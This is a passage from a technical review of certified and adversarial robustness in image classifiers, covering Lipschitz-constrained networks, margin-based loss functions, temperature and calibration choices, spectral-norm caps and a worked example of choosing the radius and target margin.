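Training on generated images raises accuracy more at larger radii. The accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network rose by 3.2 points on clean images, 6.0 at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. The corresponding gains for BRONet were 5.6, 7.7, 10.2 and 12.0 points. A shortage of data therefore seems to reduce accuracy more at a larger radius, even when L is fixed, although the training settings may have differed between the runs with and without generated images. The earlier bound on the robust gap does not depend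 on the radius, but it is consistent with these results because it is only an upper limit and concerns squared loss.

When training data are scarce, a larger network can be less robust. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, the 512-million-parameter network did better than the 256-million-parameter one at every radius.

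On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, compared with 40.7% for BRONet, which was trained with generated images. A separate LipNeXt network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network. Hu and colleagues give no ImageNet results for 72/255 or 108/255.

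On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 35.0% at a perturbation radius of 36/255 to 25.9% at 72/255 and 18.0% at 108/255. It fell by about half between the smallest and largest radius, compared with about a third for the best CIFAR-10 network.

These certificates rely on the weight matrices being exactly orthogonal. LipNeXt's training uses reduced numerical precision and an approximation that introduces small errors, which it corrects once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole procedure.

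Training tends to use nearly all the steepness that the constraint allows. Hu and colleagues note that several other architectures allow layers flatter than orthogonal ones, but their layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. This agrees with the earlier argument that fitting the labels with a sufficient margin requires a minimum L.

The results do not test the law of robustness for isoperimetric inputs. That law assumes inputs scaled to a diameter of about 1, whereas two CIFAR-10 images can be up to 55 apart. In the law's units, these networks may have an L of up to 55. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each and a model with 64 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 1.5, so the networks can easily satisfy the law, even before we account for its small constants.

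### Comparison with adversarial training

The CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues has an accuracy of 73.71% under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still cited it as the state of the art for robustness measured by attack. Its training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy would plateau near 90% and estimated that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

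We cannot directly compare this figure with LipNeXt's 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, because a certificate at that radius covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 1.9/255. Robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to 8/255.

The 73.71% may also be too high because it comes from attacks, and the 55.8% may be too low because it comes from certificates. Even so, the adversarially trained network withstands known attacks on more images than LipNeXt certifies, at about four times the ℓ∞ radius that LipNeXt's certificate covers.

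## Choosing the radius and the Lipschitz constant for training

In adversarial training, the designer chooses the perturbation radius ρ, and training determines the Lipschitz constant L. In a Lipschitz-constrained network, the designer fixes L, and the loss function determines how large the margins become and therefore which radii the network can certify. In both cases robustness depends on the margin relative to Lρ, so a designer who sets ρ or L without checking the other may set a robustness target that the data do not allow.

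### Setting a target margin

A network that outputs a vector of scores and has Lipschitz constant L certifies a radius ρ at an input if its margin there, the top score's lead over the second-highest, is at least √2·Lρ. For an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141, the lead must be at least about 0.20 when L is 1 and 6.4 when L is 32.

Brau and colleagues derive the hinge loss max(0, √2·Lρ − margin) directly from this condition. Once every training image has a margin of at least √2·Lρ, the loss is zero and no longer increases the margins. New images often have smaller margins than training images, so many of them may have margins below √2·Lρ.

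A smoother alternative is cross-entropy with an offset m and a temperature t. It subtracts m from the right class's score, divides all scores by t, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. For two classes this gives

loss = t·log(1 + exp((m − margin)/t))

Brau and colleagues give √2·Lρ as a typical offset. At a very low temperature, the formula becomes the hinge loss with target m. At a high temperature, it is almost a straight line, so extra margin reduces the loss by nearly the same amount for every image.

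When m is 0.20 and the temperature is 0.1, a small increase in margin reduces the loss 28 times as much for an image with a margin of 0.20 as for one with a margin of 0.60. At a temperature of 1, the ratio is only 1.25. Training at a high temperature therefore keeps enlarging margins that already meet the target. This fits Brau and colleagues' observation that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

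Béthune and colleagues instead multiply the scores by the temperature, so their temperature is 1/t and a high value favours clean accuracy. *LipSSD* (2026) uses the same convention for object detection. It applies the temperature only to the classification loss, not to the loss for the position of the box around each object.

### How the temperature trades accuracy for robustness

Béthune and colleagues show that, for networks with an L of at most 1, minimizing the cross-entropy approaches maximum accuracy on the training set as t approaches 0. As t grows, the minimizer comes closer to maximizing the average certified radius, with the radius counted as negative for misclassified inputs. They prove that a classifier that maximizes this average can have an error arbitrarily close to one half, even for two classes that do not overlap.

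In a small example of the trade-off, the inputs lie on a line and the model outputs a single score with a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1. Half of the inputs are at 0 and have the label +1. The rest have the label −1, with 45% of all inputs at 3 and 5% at −0.4, so the half-separation h is 0.2. The following values come from minimizing the cross-entropy without an offset.

| Temperature t | Score at 0 | Score at −0.4 | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.15 | Certified at radius 0.5 |
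|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.91 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.07 | 100% | 95% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 100% | 100% | 45% |

At a temperature of 1, the best function misclassifies the rare group and gains large margins everywhere else. Below a temperature of about 0.14, it classifies the rare group correctly, but the score at 0 must be much smaller. The radius determines which result is better. At a radius of 0.5, an adversary can move the inputs at 0 and −0.4 to the same point, so no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy. At a radius of 0.15, which is below h, a perfect classifier exists, so the best function at a temperature of 1 misclassifies 5% of the inputs unnecessarily.

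On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 0.4 million parameters and varied the parameters of three losses: cross-entropy, hinge loss, and a combination of hinge loss and average score. Clean and robust accuracy formed a Pareto front, a curve along which improving one lowers the other. Changing the parameters of any of the three losses moved the networks along this front, so we can learn little about what an architecture can do from a single result with a constrained network.

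The temperature also affects how much data a network needs. Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. At high t, the gap between training and validation accuracy was small, but accuracy soon levelled off. At low t, closing the gap took more examples. We expect the same pattern from changing L, since a higher t acts like a lower L.

The VC dimension has also been bounded for classifiers that abstain whenever the size of the score is below a target margin m. The upper and lower bounds are both proportional to (1/m)^d, where d is the number of input dimensions. In 12 dimensions, halving m multiplies both bounds by 4,096. A larger target therefore makes the class simpler, but a target is useful only if the data can support it.

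### Distributing margins across examples

With L fixed, increasing the margin at one input can reduce the margin at another, as in the example above. Several recent losses differ mainly in which inputs they favour.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·Lρ. If this class wins, the network abstains. Suppose L is 1, the radius ρ is 36/255 and the two highest scores are 1.0 and 0.7. The extra class then scores 0.90 and loses, so the prediction is certified. If the runner-up scores 0.85 instead, the extra class scores 1.05 and the network abstains. Ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, therefore trains the network to make certifiable predictions. A later loss, EMMA, adjusts the offset for each example according to the closest competing class, instead of using the same offset against every class.

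Another method, certificate regularization, subtracts a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy of each correctly classified example. The reward never stops growing, so images with large margins can continue to dominate training. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, propose the opposite. Their logit annealing loss is

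−t·(1 − p)^β·log p

where p is the predicted probability of the right class after the offset and temperature. The factor (1 − p)^β reduces the loss at inputs with large margins. If β is 2, the factor is 0.25 for a p of 0.5 and 0.0025 for a p of 0.95.

In an experiment on CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization increased the variance of the radii from 0.073 to 0.100, while logit annealing increased it only to 0.080. The gain from logit annealing was therefore less concentrated in a few images.

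The effect of logit annealing on certified accuracy depends on the dataset and the radius. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from adding it to an otherwise similar network.

| Dataset and network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet with 37 million parameters | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet with 68 million parameters | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
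| CIFAR-10 with 4 million generated images, LiResNet | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

We would expect the losses at 108/255 in the first two rows if training stops enlarging margins that are already large enough. The last two rows show gains at that radius, so losses there are not inevitable. On ImageNet, many images may start with margins so small that shifting training effort toward those images helps even at the largest radius.

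Lai and colleagues justify the logit annealing loss by arguing that a network with a small L has too little Rademacher complexity to achieve large margins on every training image. Their complexity bound is proportional to L times the average length of an input. For CIFAR images with pixel values between 0 and 1, that length is about 28, so the resulting limit on margins is uninformative when L and the target margin are both 1. Constrained networks have also fitted random labels and reached almost perfect certified accuracy on training images. The support for logit annealing therefore comes from its measured gains rather than from this theorem.

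### Adjusting L during training

Most constrained networks keep L at 1 and change the temperature. *LiST* instead keeps the temperature at 1 and uses calibration to choose L. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

After each pass through the training data, the procedure uses separate images to find the temperature T that would best calibrate the network, then divides L by T. For example, if the network is overconfident and T is 1.25, an L of 40 becomes 32. If the network is underconfident, T is below 1 and L rises. In the *LiST* experiment, L rose at first, then fell, and settled near the same value from four different starting values. Once L settles, the procedure freezes it and adds the calibration images to the training set.

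Changing L during training leads the network to learn a different function, whereas rescaling a finished network's scores leaves every certified radius the same. In one comparison, networks trained with an L of about 32 were the best calibrated, but calibrating a network trained with an L of 1 required multiplying its scores by only about 1.85. *LiST* attributes the difference mainly to the second network's lower accuracy, which makes lower confidence appropriate.

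Calibration concerns confidence on clean inputs and does not involve ρ, so it does not determine a suitable radius on its own. *LiST* uses the offset for that purpose. Each offset has its own calibrated L, so varying the offset gives a series of calibrated networks with different combinations of accuracy and robustness. A designer still has to choose among them according to the radius that matters.

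### Limiting L in adversarial training

Adversarial training can also include a limit on L. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2019) fixes the perturbation radius and caps the spectral norm of every layer at a value β. The procedure scales down a layer's weights only if their norm exceeds β, and then only until it equals β. The caps multiply across layers, so eight layers with a β of 1.5 allow an L of up to about 26.

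They tried four to six values of β for each network and chose the one that performed best on 500 validation images. The accuracies below are for the type of attack used in training, except in the last row. All rows except the SVHN row are for CIFAR-10.

| Network and attack | Training / test accuracy without a cap | Training / test accuracy with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, iterative ℓ2 attack | 99% / 50% | 92% / 62% |
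| AlexNet, iterative ℓ∞ attack | 99% / 44% | 86% / 54% |
| Inception, iterative ℓ∞ attack | 98% / 48% | 62% / 56% |
| ResNet, iterative ℓ2 attack | 99% / 49% | 100% / 55% |
| AlexNet on SVHN, iterative ℓ2 attack | 100% / 78% | 85% / 81% |
| AlexNet, no attack | 100% / 79% | 100% / 79% |

The cap raised test accuracy in every case with an attack, but made no difference to AlexNet without one. The change in the robust gap did not reliably show how much test accuracy improved. Inception's gap fell from 50 to 6 percentage points, but only 8 points of that drop came from higher test accuracy, and the other 36 came from lower training accuracy. ResNet's gap fell by only 5 points, yet its test accuracy improved almost as much as Inception's.

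Farnia and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap in which the radius and the layer norms reinforce each other. If the radius equals the smallest slope of the loss near the data, raising every norm from 1 to 1.5 in an eight-layer network increases the term containing both by a factor of about 5,400, but increases the margins by a factor of at most 26. Unlike the envelope bound for arbitrary Lipschitz functions, this bound covers specific attacks on neural networks, where changing the weights also changes the perturbation the attack finds.

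Their cap does not provide a certificate, because it relies on a single step of the power method per update, which can underestimate a layer's norm. Their ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, about 2.44, is also hard to compare with the certified radii above because they probably rescaled the inputs. They set the radius to 5% of the inputs' average ℓ2 norm, which implies an average norm of about 49, and images with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically have much smaller norms.

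### Varying the radius

A designer can also start with a radius at or near 0 and raise it gradually to its final value over the first part of training. The earlier regression example suggests why this might help. Starting from a constant model, increasing the slope reduces the robust error at an initial rate of 2/3 − ρ. At a radius of 0.5, this is a quarter of the rate without an adversary, although the best slope is 1 in both cases. A small initial radius would therefore move the model away from the constant solution faster. The example is only an analogy for deep networks, and a schedule cannot remove a conflict between classes at the final radius.

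Another option is to give each training example its own radius, as Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed in 2019. Each image starts with a stored radius, which the procedure updates by attacking the image:

1. Attack the image at its current radius plus a small step. If the network still classifies it correctly, raise the radius by that step.
2. If this attack succeeds, attack again at the current radius. If the network is now correct, keep the radius.
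3. If the second attack also succeeds, lower the radius by one step.

With a step of 1/255 and a current radius of 5/255, the new radius is 6/255, 5/255 or 4/255, and training then uses perturbations within it. Balaji and colleagues reported higher clean accuracy but slightly lower robustness than with a uniform radius.

Ding and colleagues' 2020 margin-maximization method sets the radius more directly. For each correctly classified input, it finds the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary and reduces the loss at that point, which moves the boundary away from the input. An upper limit keeps the method from increasing this distance indefinitely. For misclassified inputs, the method uses ordinary training on the clean input. The distance to the boundary can grow through a larger margin or a flatter function.

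The main objection to individual radii is that a smaller radius on a hard example may only hide an error. Suppose that, after training with Balaji and colleagues' rule, 800 of 1,000 images have a radius of at least 8/255 and survive attacks within it. The other 200 have a radius of 2/255 and fail when attacked at 3/255. The robust training error is 0 if we test each image at its own radius and 20% if we test them all at 8/255.

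A smaller radius is justified if a larger one would make two classes overlap or change what the image shows. On CIFAR-10, no pair of training images conflicts at 8/255, so no image needs a smaller radius to keep the classes separate. Label changes may justify a smaller radius for some images, but a failed attack does not identify which ones, because the network may be wrong. Comparing the trained networks at the same fixed ρ on held-out data would show whether setting the radius for each image helps.

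### Early stopping

Early stopping limits robust overfitting by keeping the version of the network that performed best on held-out data during training. After each pass through the training data, the designer measures accuracy on a validation set attacked at the chosen radius, or certified accuracy if L is known, and saves the network if the result has improved. Clean validation accuracy can keep rising while robust accuracy falls, so it can't replace either measure.

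The laws of robustness are a reason to stop training near the noise level, but they do not determine when to stop, because that level is unknown and the laws concern clean training error. In the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet experiments described earlier, robust test accuracy began to fall when the researchers first lowered the learning rate, so it is sensible to check robust accuracy more often at that point.

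The validation set has to be large enough to detect a real change. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 500 images and 0.7 with 5,000. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favours those that scored well by chance, so the final error should be measured on a separate test set. Early stopping does not help a network that is still underfitting, and some Lipschitz-constrained networks keep improving over thousands of passes through the training data.

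### A worked choice of both numbers

Suppose a designer wants to train an image classifier with a Lipschitz constant L of 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, distances are Euclidean, and the network outputs a vector of scores. The designer has 50,000 labelled images for training and 5,000 for validation.

After removing duplicates and checking for wrong labels, the designer finds that the closest two images of different classes are 1.2 apart. The estimated half-separation h is 0.6, though the true value may be smaller.

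The designer sets the radius ρ to 0.25, which is less than h/2. This leaves room for pairs closer than h. It also avoids a conflict that arises once ρ reaches h/2, between zero robust squared loss and the ceiling L < 1/ρ. The designer then asks people to label some images perturbed within 0.25, and would lower ρ if the labels often changed.

**Target margin.** With an L of 1, an adversary with this radius can reduce the margin by up to √2 × 0.25, or 0.35. The images in the closest pair are 1.2 apart, and their two scores must change order over that distance. The smaller of the two images' margins can therefore be at most √2·h, or 0.85, where h is half the distance. The adversary can remove at least 0.35/0.85, or 42%, of that smaller margin.

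In general, this minimum share is ρ/h for any L, which is the main practical result of considering the two numbers together. A designer who wants the adversary to remove at most half of each margin needs a target of 0.71, which is possible here. Limiting the share to a third would require a target of 1.06, which is too high for the closest pair.

For a network with a single score, the largest possible margin at the closest pair is h. Béthune and colleagues suggest that a target equal to the full distance between the classes still allows perfect accuracy. That target is twice this maximum, because reaching it would require the score to change by twice the distance between the two closest inputs.

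With an offset of 0.71, the designer trains networks at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 and compares their certified accuracy at radius 0.25 on the validation images. Suppose the best network has a certified accuracy of 80% on training images and 62% on validation images after 100 passes, and 88% and 60% after 200. The gap has grown from 18 to 28 points and validation accuracy has fallen, so the designer keeps the earlier network. More data or a higher temperature may reduce the gap.

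If training and validation accuracy are both low, the network is underfitting, and a lower temperature, a smaller offset or a larger network may help. If clean validation accuracy is high but certified accuracy is low, the margins are too small for an L of 1, and a larger offset or higher temperature is worth trying. In adversarial training, the designer could use the same radius and choose a cap on the layer norms based on robust validation accuracy.

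| Choice | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Half-separation h | Estimated at 0.6 | Measurement on a sample, which cannot underestimate the true value |
| Radius ρ | 0.25 | Theorem that a robust classifier exists if ρ is below the true h; judgement about how much room to leave |
| Target margin | 0.71 | Theorems for the certificate and the maximum of √2·h; judgement for the share of one half |
| Temperature | Best of three on validation images | Experience; theory describes only the extremes |
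| Stopping point | 100 passes | Experience and validation results |
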